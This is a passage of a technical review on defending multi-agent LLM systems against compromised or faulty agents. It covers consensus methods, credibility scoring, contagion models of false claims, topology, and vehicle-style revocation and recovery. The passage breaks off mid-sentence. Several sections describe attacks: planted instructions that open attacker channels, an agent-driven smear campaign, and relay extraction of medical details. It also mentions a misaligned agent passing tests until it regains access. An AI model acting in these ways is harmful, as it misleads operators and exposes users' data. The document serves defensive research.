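*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tested CP-WBFT against agents that gave wrong answers and claimed complete confidence in them. It compared CP-WBFT with the paper's own method, Self-Anchored Consensus (SAC), which adapts the trimming rule to text. Each agent scores its neighbours' answers itself, drops up to *f* of the lowest-scoring answers if they score below its own, and revises its answer using the rest. The agents repeat this for six rounds.

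One test compared CP-WBFT and SAC on problems from a mathematics competition, using four honest agents running on GPT-5.6-sol and three adversaries. All four honest agents solved every problem before the discussion. Afterwards, the majority of honest agents was right on only 10% of problems under CP-WBFT and 93.3% under SAC. Another test used 100 maths problems and a team of four GPT-4o mini agents, two weaker honest agents and one adversary. The honest majority was right on 38% to 49% of problems under CP-WBFT and 78% to 79% under SAC, depending on how the agents were connected.

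SAC mostly preserved what the strong agents could already do. The GPT-4o mini agents had solved about 80% of the problems alone. In the GPT-5.6-sol test, a plain majority vote on the first answers would have beaten both methods, because four of the seven agents were right every time. With seven agents and six rounds, SAC also needs 91 model calls per question, whereas a plain vote needs seven.

The method mathematically guarantees that, in a suitable network, every answer an agent keeps scores at least as high as the worst-scoring answer from a reliable agent. But an agent that scores answers badly can still keep a false answer and discard a true one. Lee and colleagues warn that an overconfident agent could stay wrong this way even with reliable neighbours. They tested the method only on questions with checkable answers, and their adversaries replayed weak models' answers instead of arguing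 persuasively for false ones.

### Weighting agents by their record

A team that answers many questions can also learn which agents to trust. In the system by Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, every agent starts with the same credibility score, for example 0.5. After each question, a judge rates the team's answer from −1 to 1 and estimates how much each agent contributed to it. The system then updates the scores:

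new score = old score × (1 + learning rate × contribution × rating)

Agents with higher scores have more influence on later answers. With a learning rate of 0.2, an agent's score would fall from 0.5 to 0.45 if it were responsible for half of a completely wrong answer.

The main tests used five agents, three of them instructed to introduce subtle errors. GPT-4o mini was the judge. With Qwen2.5 7B agents on school maths problems, credibility scores raised accuracy by 10.5 percentage points to 75.5%, compared with the same team without scores. Accuracy also rose for most other combinations of model and task, but fell by 7 points for one.

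Plain majority voting still beat the credibility system on school maths. It should have failed because three of the five agents were adversaries, but some adversaries switched to the right answer during the discussion. Ebrahimi and colleagues suggest that honest agents may have persuaded them, so a determined attacker would probably be harder to outvote.

The system also depends heavily on its judge. Accuracy fell sharply when a much smaller model replaced GPT-4o mini, and even GPT-4o mini judged programming tasks poorly. On 50 such tasks, a single agent got 32% right before discussion, while teams using credibility scores got only 12% to 16% right after discussion with the adversaries. A stronger judge might fix this, but Ebrahimi and colleagues acknowledge that it might then be better to give the judge the task directly.

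### When copies of one model fail together

The main objection to all these methods is that they assume a limited number of bad agents. That assumption is reasonable for computers that fail independently, but if five agents run on the same model, a question that exposes a flaw in it can make all five fail at once.

Suppose five agents each answer 20% of questions wrongly, and those that get a question wrong all give the same wrong answer. The table shows how often the majority is wrong.

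| How the agents' errors are related | One agent wrong | Majority of five wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 5.8% |
| Half of each agent's errors are shared by all | 20% | 11% |
| Fully shared | 20% | 20% |

Suppose five agents each give a wrong answer 20% of the time, and the system decides by majority vote. If their errors are independent, voting removes more than two-thirds of them. If the errors are fully shared, the four extra agents add expense without improving accuracy, and their agreement makes a wrong answer look more reliable. If half of the errors are shared, adding more agents cannot bring the error rate below 10%.

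Honest mistakes also weaken a majority vote's protection against liars. If one of five agents always gives the wrong answer and the other four each err independently 20% of the time, the majority is wrong 18% of the time, which is almost as bad as asking a single honest agent.

Real models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models guessing at random among three wrong options would match a third of the time. Models from the same developer had more errors in common, but the more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across developers. Newer models may differ, but these results are a reason to doubt that using models from several companies makes a team's errors independent.

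Discussion can add shared errors. The four GPT-5.6-sol agents had each solved every problem alone, but after six rounds of SAC they were right 93% of the time on average. Their majority answer was also right 93% of the time, as would be expected if all four got the same problems wrong. Teams can reduce this risk by saving every agent's answer before any agent reads another's, though this doesn't help if they all read the same poisoned document.

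### Which answers a team can vote on

Voting works best when software can tell whether two answers are the same, as it can with numbers, multiple-choice answers and yes-or-no decisions. Software can also compare two differently written programs by running them on the same inputs and checking whether their results match.

Two good plans, by contrast, may have nothing in common. If one moves a company's data gradually and the other moves it all at once, mixing their steps could lose the data. Long reports can't be meaningfully averaged either. A system can represent each text numerically, as G-Safeguard does with messages, and choose the text closest to the average. Ebrahimi and colleagues used this approach in some tests, but it selects the most typical text, which may not be the most accurate. On open-ended research questions, weighting the average by credibility raised the share of partly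 correct answers by only 2 percentage points, and no answer was fully correct.

Actions in sequence are harder still, because each one changes the situation for the next. Once an agent has deleted a folder or sent an email, the others can't outvote it. Teams can often vote on a narrower question instead:

| Output | What the team can vote on | What the vote can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Long report | Whether each factual claim is true | Important omissions and a misleading overall argument |
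| Plan | Which complete plan to use, or whether it breaks a stated rule | A flaw that all the agents overlook |
| Actions in sequence | Whether to allow the next action that nobody can undo | Harm from many small actions that look safe |

These votes are useful only if the agents check the evidence separately.

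## Choosing who can talk to whom

The topology of a network, meaning which agents can send messages to which, limits how well agents can correct each other, because an agent taking a vote can count only the opinions that reach it. Topology also determines how many agents a compromised or faulty agent can mislead. An agent that hears from only one other has little chance of learning that it is wrong, but each added connection gives it another chance to pick up a mistake.

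In *Mind Viruses*, beliefs spread poorly when the first agent could message only one other agent. Removing links between agents in this way would probably make corrections spread poorly too.

### How many links are enough, and how many are too many

Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, put both effects into one model. They follow a single false claim through a network in which each agent is always in one of four states:

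- A susceptible agent has neither the claim nor a correction of it.
- An exposed agent has received the claim but has not repeated it.
- An infectious agent asserts the claim, relies on it or forwards it as true.
- A corrected agent has rejected the claim and still has the evidence against it.

An exposed agent either adopts the claim or rejects it. An infectious agent keeps repeating the claim until it is corrected. A corrected agent can lose its evidence, for example when the system clears its conversation history, and become susceptible again. An agent can also check the claim before anyone sends it, and go straight from susceptible to corrected.

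The reproduction number, the average number of further agents to which one affected agent passes the claim early on, is then

reproduction number = susceptibility × exposure per link × connectivity

- Susceptibility is the chance that an agent that receives the claim goes on to repeat it, allowing for agents that already have a correction.
- Exposure per link is how often, on average, an infectious agent puts the claim to one neighbour before a correction stops it.
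- Connectivity is the spectral radius that Xie and colleagues also use. If every agent has the same number of links, it equals that number.

The claim tends to multiply if the result is above 1 and to die out if it is below 1.

The other half of the model covers the benefit of links. Each agent forms its own opinion, hears one opinion from each neighbour, and follows the majority. Suppose a network has 32 agents, each right 65% of the time, and the designer wants each to be right 90% of the time after the vote. That takes 17 opinions, including the agent's own, so each agent needs 16 links. If exposure per link is 0.12, the reproduction number at 16 links is 1.92 times the susceptibility. The network can reach this accuracy and keep the reproduction number below 1 only if susceptibility is below about 0.52.

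| Susceptibility | Reproduction number at 16 links | Numbers of links that meet both requirements |
|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 0.32 | 16 to 31 (everyone linked to everyone) |
| 1/3 | 0.64 | 16 to 24 |
| 2/3 | 1.28 | None |

No topology works in the last row, so the designer has to make the agents more sceptical or correct them faster. In the other two rows, the safest choice is to give every agent exactly 16 links, because Niu and colleagues prove that no network in which every agent has at least 16 links can have a lower reproduction number.

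The reproduction number does not measure how far a claim could eventually spread. With 34 agents, a designer could form two separate groups of 17 in which every agent hears from all the others in its group. Each agent would still have 16 links, so neither its accuracy nor the reproduction number would change, but a claim that started in one group could never reach the other. However, the two groups might settle on different answers.

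### Testing the threshold

Niu and colleagues ran 21,000 simulations of 32-agent networks and counted a run as an outbreak if at least seven agents repeated the claim. With a susceptibility of one third, outbreaks occurred in 4.6% of runs at 16 links, where the reproduction number is 0.64, and in 19.6% at 30 links, where it is 1.20. Some claims spread widely even with a reproduction number below the threshold of 1, and most died out when it was just above 1. A designer who can't accept a one-in-twenty chance of an outbreak needs a reproduction number well below 1.

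The researchers also tested six agents running on grok-4.3 with 36 invented two-choice questions. Each agent had a private source with a stated reliability between 74% and 90%, and each message from a colleague had a stated reliability of 80%. The researchers planted a wrong answer in one agent and counted how many of its neighbours adopted it. For 12 of the questions, they tracked the wrong answer until it stopped spreading.

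| Links per agent | Neighbours that adopted the wrong answer, on average | Share of neighbours | Share of the other five agents eventually affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 33% | 20% |
| 4 | 1.33 | 33% | 33% |
| 5 | 1.67 | 33% | 33% |

More links exposed more agents, but each exposed agent was no more likely to adopt the false belief. This is a weak test of how real errors spread, because in all 420 decisions the model followed whichever source had the higher stated reliability. Two of the six private sources were rated below the competing source's 80%, so the researchers' setup in effect fixed the adoption rate at one-third. They acknowledge that they tested instruction following, not how often agents catch each other's false beliefs.

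The experiment shows why a small team can have a reproduction number above 1 without a runaway outbreak. When each agent had five links, the wrong answer reached everyone at once, the agents with weak sources adopted it, and there was no one else left to persuade. In the ring, where each agent had two links, an agent that rejected the answer could also keep it from reaching agents further along.

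The inputs to the 32-agent example are also illustrative, and real values could differ greatly. When Xie and colleagues tracked a codeword through five fully connected agents, their best fit implied an exposure per link of about 15 (0.37 divided by 0.025), compared with 0.12 in the example. With four links each, the reproduction number would be about 59. They warn that this ratio is unreliable when agents almost never drop the error, as in this test. Still, the gap between 0.12 and 15 shows how much the safe number of links depends on how soon agents stop repeating a claim.

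The model's estimate of voting accuracy is optimistic because it assumes that agents make mistakes independently. If all the agents shared half of their errors, a vote among agents that are each right 65% of the time could be right at most 82.5% of the time, and no number of links would reach the 90% target. The model also leaves out repeated discussion, claims that change as they pass from agent to agent, and attackers that choose their words or targets to suit the network. The grok-4.3 experiment did not test the trade-off, because it measured how the error spread but not how much the same links improved accuracy.

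### Limits on messages and forwards

The results so far assume that an agent with more links sends more messages. Niu and colleagues prove that if each agent instead has a fixed message budget to divide among its neighbours, adding links no longer raises the early threshold. The reproduction number is then susceptibility × budget, regardless of how many links each agent has.

If an affected agent can send ten messages before someone corrects it, and each has a 5% chance of convincing its reader, it will convince an average of about 0.5 agents. This is true whether it sends one message to each of ten agents or two to each of five. But this calculation describes only the start of the spread, so the chance of an outbreak still varied with the number of links in the simulations with a fixed message budget. At the highest susceptibility, it ranged from 16% to 28%.

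A limit on message rate can act as such a budget only if it counts how many agents read each message. If a hundred agents read one forum post and each has a 5% chance of believing it, five of them will believe it on average. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, calculate from published attack rates that a channel with ten readers is enough for one compromised agent to start an outbreak, even against the most resistant model in one benchmark. Where agents are closely linked, they recommend capping how many agents a message can reach and adding circuit breakers, which automatically halt activity once it passes a set level.

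The budget also has to cover the whole time an agent stays compromised or faulty. An agent that may send ten messages a day and goes uncorrected for three days has a budget of thirty, so halving the time to correction helps as much as halving the rate. A budget that is too small also blocks useful messages. In the 32-agent example, every agent has to send its opinion to 16 others, so a budget of ten messages would be too small.

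Rate limits do little against a message that needs only one forward from each agent, like the one that circulated on Microsoft's internal platform. A cap on how many handoffs a message can go through in a row would have stopped it. If the system drops a message after three handoffs, a chain like Microsoft's ends at the third agent it reaches. If every agent instead forwards the message to two new ones, it reaches at most 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 agents.

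An agent can defeat a simple count of how often a message has been forwarded by rewriting the message so that it looks new, so the count has to follow the content. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends taint tracing, which tags each piece of data with its origin and carries the tag through every later step. A forwarding limit could use the same tags, but it might also stop a genuine warning after its third handoff.

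### Chains, flat teams and hierarchies

Most teams are too small for a threshold to matter much, and their developers choose among a few standard communication structures. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) is an early comparison of these structures. The researchers tested six existing systems of two to five agents on programming, maths, translation and judging texts, using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. They made one agent in each system faulty, either by rewriting its instructions so that it made subtle mistakes or by inserting errors into its messages.

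| Structure | How messages flow | Loss of performance |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | One agent directs or judges others, which also talk to each other | 5.5% |
| Flat | All the agents talk to each other | 10.5% |
| Chain | Each agent passes its work to the next | 23.7% |

The order was the same for both models and both ways of introducing errors. The figures are less certain, because the paper's conclusion gives larger losses for hierarchies (12.1% and 9.2%). The systems also differed in their tasks as well as their links. One of the two chain systems and one of the two flat systems did only programming, where errors did the most harm, while both hierarchical systems did all four tasks.

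Huang and colleagues think that hierarchies did best because the agent at the top sees several versions of the same answer. If so, a hierarchy in which each worker does a different job would lack this benefit, even with the same links, because the manager would have no rival answers to compare.

A chain can also recover much of its lost performance. In a three-agent programming chain, the share of tasks solved fell from 76.2% to 43.3% when one agent had faulty instructions. It rose back to 75.0% after the researchers told every agent that it could challenge the others' work and added an inspector that read and corrected all messages. Both changes added a check on each piece of work, which the plain chain lacked.

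### Why more links help against random failures

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ResMAS*, found that teams with more agents and more links generally coped better with failures, which seems to contradict the contagion model. They tested 30 randomly wired teams on a chess task, in which agents read their neighbours' answers over several rounds and then voted. In each round, every agent had a set chance, the failure rate, of giving a random answer. They calculated resilience as a team's average accuracy across failure rates from 0 to 100%, divided by its accuracy without failures.

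Zhou and colleagues then trained a model to design resilient networks and also improved the agents' instructions. In these optimised teams, extra agents helped more reliably than extra links. On hard maths problems, ten agents scored 0.813 with 10 links and 0.806 with 30, while twenty agents with 20 links scored 0.849. In one example, the *ResMAS* design gave every agent the same number of links, an arrangement that also keeps the reproduction number lowest in the contagion model.

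The two results are compatible because they concern different kinds of error. Other agents have little reason to adopt a random answer, and agents that fail at random often give different wrong answers. An agent that fails in one round may well recover in the next. An extra link then mostly gives an agent another chance to hear a good answer. But when agents find a false claim convincing, those that accept it all give the same wrong answer and keep giving it, so an extra link can bring in another copy of the error.

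*MADBench (2026)*, a set of tests for teams of agents that debate, found that attacks by three compromised agents succeeded 28.3% of the time when the three coordinated and 11.3% when they acted independently. The success rate was lowest, at 5.7%, when they told different agents different things, which is the kind of lying central to the Byzantine generals problem.

When every agent receives the same error at the start, no agent is left to correct it. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) planted factual errors in six kinds of team running on three Qwen models. An error given to one agent lowered average accuracy by about 2 to 4 percentage points, while an error given to all the agents through a shared input lowered it by 16 to 27 points. In one team where all the agents were linked to each other, the shared error lowered accuracy from 38% to 8%.

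Yu and colleagues also show how a designer might compare topologies in advance. They measured how much each agent's output changed when its input changed, then combined these measurements along the links between agents, much as an engineer multiplies the gains along a platoon of vehicles. The predictions ranked the conditions by vulnerability in nearly the right order (the average rank correlation was 0.84, where 1 is perfect), but were less accurate about the size of each effect.

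A flat team can do better when the communication itself is faulty. *When Messages Go Wrong (2026)* compared 1,408 matched cases with such faults. Switching to a flat team rescued 19.3% to 27.0% of the runs that had failed, while switching to a different model rescued only 0.2% to 4.5%. This may be because information in a flat team can take another route when one message fails. Hierarchies did better in the Huang experiments, where the messages arrived but their content was wrong.

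### Which vehicles a car should listen to

Platoon designers face a similar choice. In *Platoon Vulnerability due to Network Topology and Targeted Vehicle*, Hendrix and Bloom compared 20 patterns of radio links in a simulated platoon of a leader and six followers, with target gaps of 10 metres. In one test, a follower braked hard for two seconds, as if someone had thrown an object in front of it. In another, an attacker shifted a follower's position data by a fixed amount for ten seconds.

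| Each follower listens to | What happened when one follower went wrong | Most damaging follower to attack |
|---|---|---|
| The car ahead | The error grew towards the rear and caused crashes several cars back | The first |
| The car ahead and the leader | The error did not grow along the line, though the car directly behind could still crash | One in the middle |
| Every other vehicle | The error did not grow along the line, but false position data made the first follower and the leader collide | One in the middle |

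Listening to the leader helps because each car gets the leader's signal directly, not through the cars in between. Listening to every car reduces the leader's influence, because the controller averages a car's responses to all the vehicles it hears from. With this setup, the first follower gave the leader only a sixth of the weight it gave when listening to the leader alone, and it collided with the leader equally hard no matter which follower the researchers attacked.

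An AI agent that gives equal weight to everything it reads could go wrong in the same way. Each additional agent it hears from reduces the weight it gives to the user's original request, which may be the source it most needs to follow.

The simulations assumed perfect radio reception, identical vehicles and one type of controller, so the crashes may not carry over to other platoons. The leader was also never attacked and drove steadily throughout. Hendrix and Bloom cite work by Pirani and colleagues that found leader-to-all links among the most resilient designs, but those links also let false data from a bad leader reach every car directly. In the simulations by Kalogiannis and colleagues, one matched attack caused a crash under the consensus controller only when it came from the leader.

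### When the bad member is at the centre

A coordinator in a team of agents has the same weakness. Few other agents can stop its errors, even though it can stop a worker's errors when it is working correctly.

In the coordinator-led teams that Xie and colleagues tested, errors spread from the coordinator to everyone, but from a worker to only 10% to 16% of agents. If errors spread the same way in a team of one coordinator and four workers, and an error is equally likely to start with any of the five, it will reach about 30% of the team on average. In a team that shares one conversation, it would reach everyone. A coordinator therefore offers good protection against random faults, but none against an attacker who can target the coordinator.

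The contagion model shows a related risk in larger networks. In a ring of 32 agents, each agent has two links, so if susceptibility × exposure per link is 0.3, the reproduction number is 0.6. If 31 workers are instead linked only to one coordinator, the network has one link fewer, but its connectivity is the square root of 31, or about 5.6. The reproduction number rises to about 1.7 because the coordinator passes on whatever it accepts to many others. A fixed message budget would remove this difference, but it might also stop the coordinator from doing its job.

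Coordinators also have authority that ordinary colleagues lack. In both systems Huang and colleagues tested, programming scores fell further when the agent assigning the work was faulty than when the agent doing it was, to 25.3 rather than 29.3 in one and 22.0 rather than 26.8 in the other. They suggest that a worker whose role is to follow instructions has trouble recognising bad ones. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security (2026)* similarly warns that a compromised coordinator can pass malicious authority to many agents below it. It lists the effect of the number and position of bad agents as an open question. In *MADBench*, a compromised orchestrator easily diverted a debate from its normal course.

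Developers can reduce the coordinator's power without removing it. An ordinary program can assign routine tasks, so that step has no language model that a message could manipulate. If the work needs a model's judgement, each worker can receive the user's original request directly and compare the coordinator's instructions with it. Workers can then catch an instruction that contradicts the request, but not a harmful one that appears to serve it. They also need permission to refuse instructions, and fixed limits on tools still have to apply when workers follow the coordinator's orders.

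A team can also acquire a centre that nobody designed, as the OpenAI agents did when one of them began handing out work.

### Links missing from the diagram

A diagram of permitted messages would not have shown the package store the OpenAI agents used. It may also leave out shared files, shared news feeds, and changes agents make to their environment.

Wang and Saxena show how much harm can spread without any messages between agents. They measured how three language models traded a single stock, and all three sold all their shares after one fake headline. They then simulated markets with hundreds of agents that traded the way these models did. With 400 agents, the headline crashed the market in every run. The agents read the same news, and each one's sales lowered the price that all the others saw.

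Reducing this overlap helped only up to a point. With 200 agents following DeepSeek's trading decisions, the headline caused a crash in 93% of runs when all of them read it and in none when only half did. With 400 agents, the market crashed every time even when only half read it. Having agents act at different times cut the crash rate for 400 agents from 100% to 13%, but 600 agents still caused a crash in 97% of runs. Designers who divide a network into groups therefore have to consider how many agents share each source and how much those agents can do at once.

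Agents can also add links while they run. Reid and colleagues describe a demonstration by the security firm Zenity Labs, in which a planted instruction made an agent set up a new chat connection and take messages from an attacker's bot. They recommend blocking all services except those on an approved list and sending all traffic between agents through monitored channels. An address that arrives in a message should count only as text, so that another agent can't open a new channel just by mentioning it.

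## Reporting, removing and recovering from a bad member

Limits on links and messages slow a bad member down, but it stays in the network and can keep trying. To remove it, someone has to decide which member is responsible, make the others ignore it, and then repair the damage. Vehicle engineers have designed most of this process but have little experience running it.

### From a false position to a revocation list

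Suppose a car broadcasts a position three metres to the left of its true one. Where traffic keeps right, that false position is in the path of oncoming cars, which warn their drivers. *A Security Credential Management System for V2X Communications* (Brecht, Therriault and colleagues, 2018) uses this example to describe the SCMS, the American system for issuing and withdrawing vehicle certificates.

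One oncoming car's camera shows the sender in its proper lane. That car prepares a report for the misbehaviour authority, which investigates such cases. The European standard for these reports, ETSI's *Intelligent Transport Systems (ITS); Security; Misbehaviour Reporting service; Release 2* (2026), requires the reporter to include the original message and name the check it failed. The reporter signs the report with one of its own short-lived certificates and encrypts it so that only the authority can read it.

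A reporter can't invent a message that the other car never sent, because the original message carries the sender's signature, but it can still lie about what its own camera saw.

The car uploads its report later, when it next has a connection, perhaps at a charging station or over the owner's home Wi-Fi, and does not wait for a verdict.

The misbehaviour authority compares reports from the same area, but the sender may have signed its messages with several certificates. Each certificate contains a number called a linkage value, which the authority uses to check whether two certificates belong to the same car. Two separate organisations, the linkage authorities, each hold a secret seed for the car and use it to calculate one half of every linkage value. The misbehaviour authority gets the encrypted halves from the certificate issuer and asks a linkage authority whether they come from the same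 car. A yes or no is enough, so the investigation need not reveal whose car it is.

If the authority decides to revoke the car, both linkage authorities hand over their seeds for the current week, and the misbehaviour authority publishes them on a signed revocation list. Every car that receives the list then does the following:

1. It calculates that week's halves from the two seeds.
2. It combines them to get the linkage values of the revoked car's certificates, normally 20 a week.
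3. It ignores any message signed with one of those certificates.
4. The next week, it applies a one-way function to each seed to get the new seeds, and repeats the process.

Nobody can run the function backwards, so the list does not expose the car's earlier journeys. Another organisation, the registration authority, stops the car from getting new certificates.

### The limits of the list

Brecht and colleagues expect every car to have room for at least 10,000 entries, which take up about 400 kilobytes. Each week, an entry expands into 20 linkage values, so a car with a full list checks incoming messages against 200,000 values. If the authority revoked one car in a thousand in a country with 100 million connected cars, the list would need 100,000 entries. Cars would then have to keep only the most relevant ones, such as those for nearby vehicles.

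The list also has to reach cars that may rarely connect to the internet. Brecht and colleagues suggest that cars pass it to each other as they drive by, and cite a simulation in which one roadside unit could supply the Zurich area within a few hours. *Towards a Zero Trust Decentralized Identity Management System for Secure Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) still describes timely distribution in dense traffic as difficult.

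An attacker could exploit these limits by getting many cars revoked. In *Misbehavior Detection in V2X Communications*, Henry (2019) warns that a malicious car can use its 20 certificates to sign 20 reports that an honest car is sending a false position. The authority therefore has to investigate the reporters as well as the accused, and can ask the linkage authorities whether the reports came from one car. But this makes reporting less private, so honest drivers may prefer not to report. Henry suggests relying more on traffic lights and other roadside equipment, which don't need privacy and normally hold one certificate at a time.

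### What is in use today

Several commercial suppliers now issue certificates for connected vehicles on American roads, according to the ITS Joint Program Office's *Vehicle-to-Everything (V2X) Security* (2024), a US Department of Transportation factsheet. The rules for withdrawing certificates are less advanced. 5GAA's *Credential Management Supporting V2X Commercial Deployments* (2025) reports that the US and Canada have no common policy for the companies that run the certificate systems. 5GAA's *Misbehaviour Detection for V2X* (2024) adds that the systems being deployed lack rules matching remedies to offences.

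The full process has worked in at least one field test. INTEGRITY Security Services (2020), which sells a misbehaviour authority service, announced that vehicle and roadside units at a US highway research centre had detected misbehaviour, reported it and received a list that removed the offending device. This is a vendor's account of a demonstration, and it does not show how well an authority would handle a large number of false reports.

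The European Commission publishes the lists of trusted certificate issuers, but ETSI notes that the certificate policy leaves the requirements for misbehaviour reporting to a future release. Europe also has no linkage authorities, so it needs another way to revoke all of a car's certificates. A French research project that ended in 2020 tested on-board checks on real roads but the central authority only in simulation, according to the CAR 2 CAR Communication Consortium's *Misbehaviour Detection and Reporting to Misbehaviour Authority* (2021). Developers of AI agents can therefore borrow a detailed design from vehicles, though that design does not yet have a long record of results.

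### What a delay costs

5GAA says detecting and fixing a case of vehicle misbehaviour can take a week. A week may be tolerable for a faulty sensor, because the car's false messages do not spread the fault to other cars. Agents that accept a harmful instruction can pass it on, so the problem may grow while someone investigates.

Suppose one agent is affected at first and the number doubles every five minutes. After *t* minutes, the number is

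affected agents = 2^(*t*/5)

If the number of affected agents starts at one and quadruples every ten minutes, an operator would face 4 after ten minutes, 64 after thirty, and 4,096 after an hour in a large enough network. Removing only the original agent after ten minutes would leave three others, which would become 12 in the next ten minutes. If the operator removed 63 of the 64 agents at thirty minutes but missed one, there would be 64 again half an hour later.

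The five-minute doubling time is an assumption. When OpenAI's agents built their second message board, more than 50 joined within a few hours, which would mean their number doubled roughly every half-hour to an hour. Growth also slows as fewer unaffected agents remain. But even at the slower pace, a process that takes a week would be too slow to help.

Unlike cars, most agents are online whenever they work, so an operator can give them credentials that expire quickly and refuse to renew a suspect's. Henry mentions this approach, called passive revocation, as an option for vehicles if they could connect more often. Under the current design, a misbehaving car can keep using its stored certificates for up to three years if nobody revokes them.

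Credential lifetimes have to suit the speed of the threat. If credentials last an hour and the operator can only refuse to renew them, a known bad agent might stay active long enough for twelve more doublings. With five-minute credentials, there would be at most one.

### Finding where the fault began

Jing and colleagues point out that containment is hard without diagnosis. The agent that causes visible damage may only have followed instructions, like the bug-report team's agent that installed the malicious software.

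A message log records who sent what to whom, and when. It can show that the installer received its task from the planner, which had received a summary from the agent that reads the reports. Provenance records, such as taint-tracing tags, let an investigator trace a sentence in the task back to an outsider's report even after two agents have reworded it. The agents should not be able to edit the log or the provenance records.

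These records show the route a message took, but not which step caused the failure. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could identify the cause. They collected failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems and had people mark the agent responsible and the decisive step, meaning the earliest step that, if corrected, would have made the task succeed. The best method named the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in only 14.2%. An operator who expelled the agent this method named would expel the wrong one almost half the time.

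*Abduct, Act, Predict* (West, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes a more accurate way to find the decisive step. A model infers the cause of a suspicious action, proposes a small correction and predicts whether the task would then have succeeded. On automatically generated teams, this method found the decisive step 47.5% of the time, compared with 16.7% for the baseline. On hand-built teams, it did so 29.3% of the time, compared with 12.1%.

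Both papers use logs of ordinary failures. An attacker would make attribution harder by trying to hide the source of the failure, though newer models may do better. For now, automatic attribution is better suited to choosing where a person should look first than to deciding which agent to remove.

Operators can also test a suspected cause directly by restoring a copy of the team from before the suspicious message, changing that message and running the task again. Since language models vary in their answers, operators would need several runs with the change and several without it. They would also need saved copies of the team and a way to rerun the work without sending real emails or payments.

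### A false accusation and a hidden source

The smear campaign on Microsoft's internal platform shows that a popular vote can be a bad way to identify a culprit. The attacker never posted in public. It got a trusted agent to publish the accusation, then nudged a few more agents to upvote the post and add invented support. The campaign drew 299 comments from 42 agents, and the agent that published the accusation wrote 108 of them. Some participants falsely claimed that the target had been "probing for access permissions".

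Microsoft Research does not report that the target lost any access. But the platform already restricted some tools for agents with low vote scores, so a campaign like this could automatically penalize both the target and any defender that others vote down.

In this case, a rule that removed any agent with ten accusers would have removed an innocent one. Checking for fake identities would not have helped, because most of the commenters were genuine, separate agents. They had all received the accusation from one source and had not made their own observations.

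ETSI's rule on evidence would have been a better safeguard. If every report had to include the signed message in which the target asked for access, the accusers would have had nothing to submit. Such evidence should count for more than the number of accusers, but a malicious reporter could still quote a genuine message out of context.

In Microsoft's relay test, an attacker used an unwitting "onboarding buddy" agent to collect private medical details from another agent. The victim's log would contain only friendly questions from the buddy, so an investigator who relied on it would blame the buddy, and the attacker could then recruit another agent.

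A search for matching text would not have found the source either, because the intermediary had written its own questions. The investigator would need to know which incoming message had prompted those questions. Microsoft Research recommends provenance logs and tracing across agents for this reason, but did not test how well they work. If the agents belong to different companies, each log may hold only part of the chain of messages.

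A sudden rise in complaints about an agent is still a good reason to review its messages, and perhaps to pause it during the review.

### The order of recovery

Suppose the agent that reads bug reports takes in a malicious report at 10:00, and at 10:30 an engineer notices that the team has installed an unknown program. A sensible recovery would go in this order:

1. **Pause.** The engineer stops all three agents from acting and saves a copy of their logs, memory and files.
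2. **Cut links.** The engineer blocks the reader's messages, deletes any that are waiting for delivery, and closes its access to shared files.
3. **Withdraw credentials.** The engineer cancels the reader's keys and login sessions, including any it gave to helper agents, in case the attacker has copied them.
4. **Find what it wrote.** The logs show every summary, note and setting that the reader has changed since 10:00.
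5. **Clean.** The engineer removes the planted text and everything based on it, and uninstalls the program. The original report has to go too, or the restarted agent may read it again.
6. **Recheck the readers.** The planner and installer both acted on the bad summary. Any agent that read their output needs checking as well.
7. **Readmit.** The reader returns with a clean memory and new credentials, and at first with fewer permissions.

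A copy has to be saved before cleaning, because cleaning destroys evidence. For example, when OpenAI rebuilt its package store, the rebuild erased the agents' first message board.

The evidence for these steps is uneven. The G-Safeguard tests support cutting links, and the INFA-Guard tests support treating misled agents as well as attackers. The results in *Mind Viruses* suggest cleaning the standing instructions first.

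Sources offer mostly advice on the remaining steps. Microsoft Research recommends quarantine when a message seems to be spreading, but gives no results for it. The software security organisation OWASP, in its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (2025), recommends having a way to shut down rogue agents and revoke their credentials quickly, and isolating the agents while investigators examine them. Before an agent returns, OWASP advises new proof of its identity and integrity, a check of the software it depends on, and a person's approval. These precautions are reasonable, but they do not show how often a cleaned agent relapses.

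Cleaning is probably the hardest step. Restoring everything to its state at 09:59 removes the planted text, but also half an hour of legitimate work by every agent that shares the files. Deleting only the affected passages saves that work, but the engineer has to find every reworded copy. Jing and colleagues suggest that dividing memory between agents may protect a system more durably than filtering prompts. Dividing memory would also leave the engineer fewer places to search.

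### Readmission depends on the cause

5GAA lists four conditions under which the authority can readmit a suspended vehicle: automatically after some time, after a remote check, after a technician has inspected it, or after a technician has replaced parts. For example, a car with a broken satellite receiver should be able to return once a certified mechanic has fixed it, though 5GAA noted in 2022 that nobody had defined the procedure.

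The conditions for readmitting an agent should similarly depend on what went wrong. An agent that failed because a data source was briefly unavailable might return automatically once the source works again. A hijacked agent needs a clean memory and a test with the kind of message that hijacked it. If a misaligned agent's aims come from its training, its operator may have to replace or retrain the model. Passing a test is also weaker evidence that such an agent is safe, because it could behave well just until it regains access.

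The operator should keep watching after any of these repairs. 5GAA gives the same advice for vehicles, because the authority may have misjudged the cause or the number of vehicles affected.

### Why quarantine should come before expulsion

A slow removal gives a bad agent more time, while a hasty one may punish an honest agent. How much certainty an operator needs depends on the cost of each mistake. Let *p* be the chance that the suspect is bad, *H* the harm it does per hour if it is, and *C* the hourly cost of pausing it if it is honest. Pausing is worthwhile when

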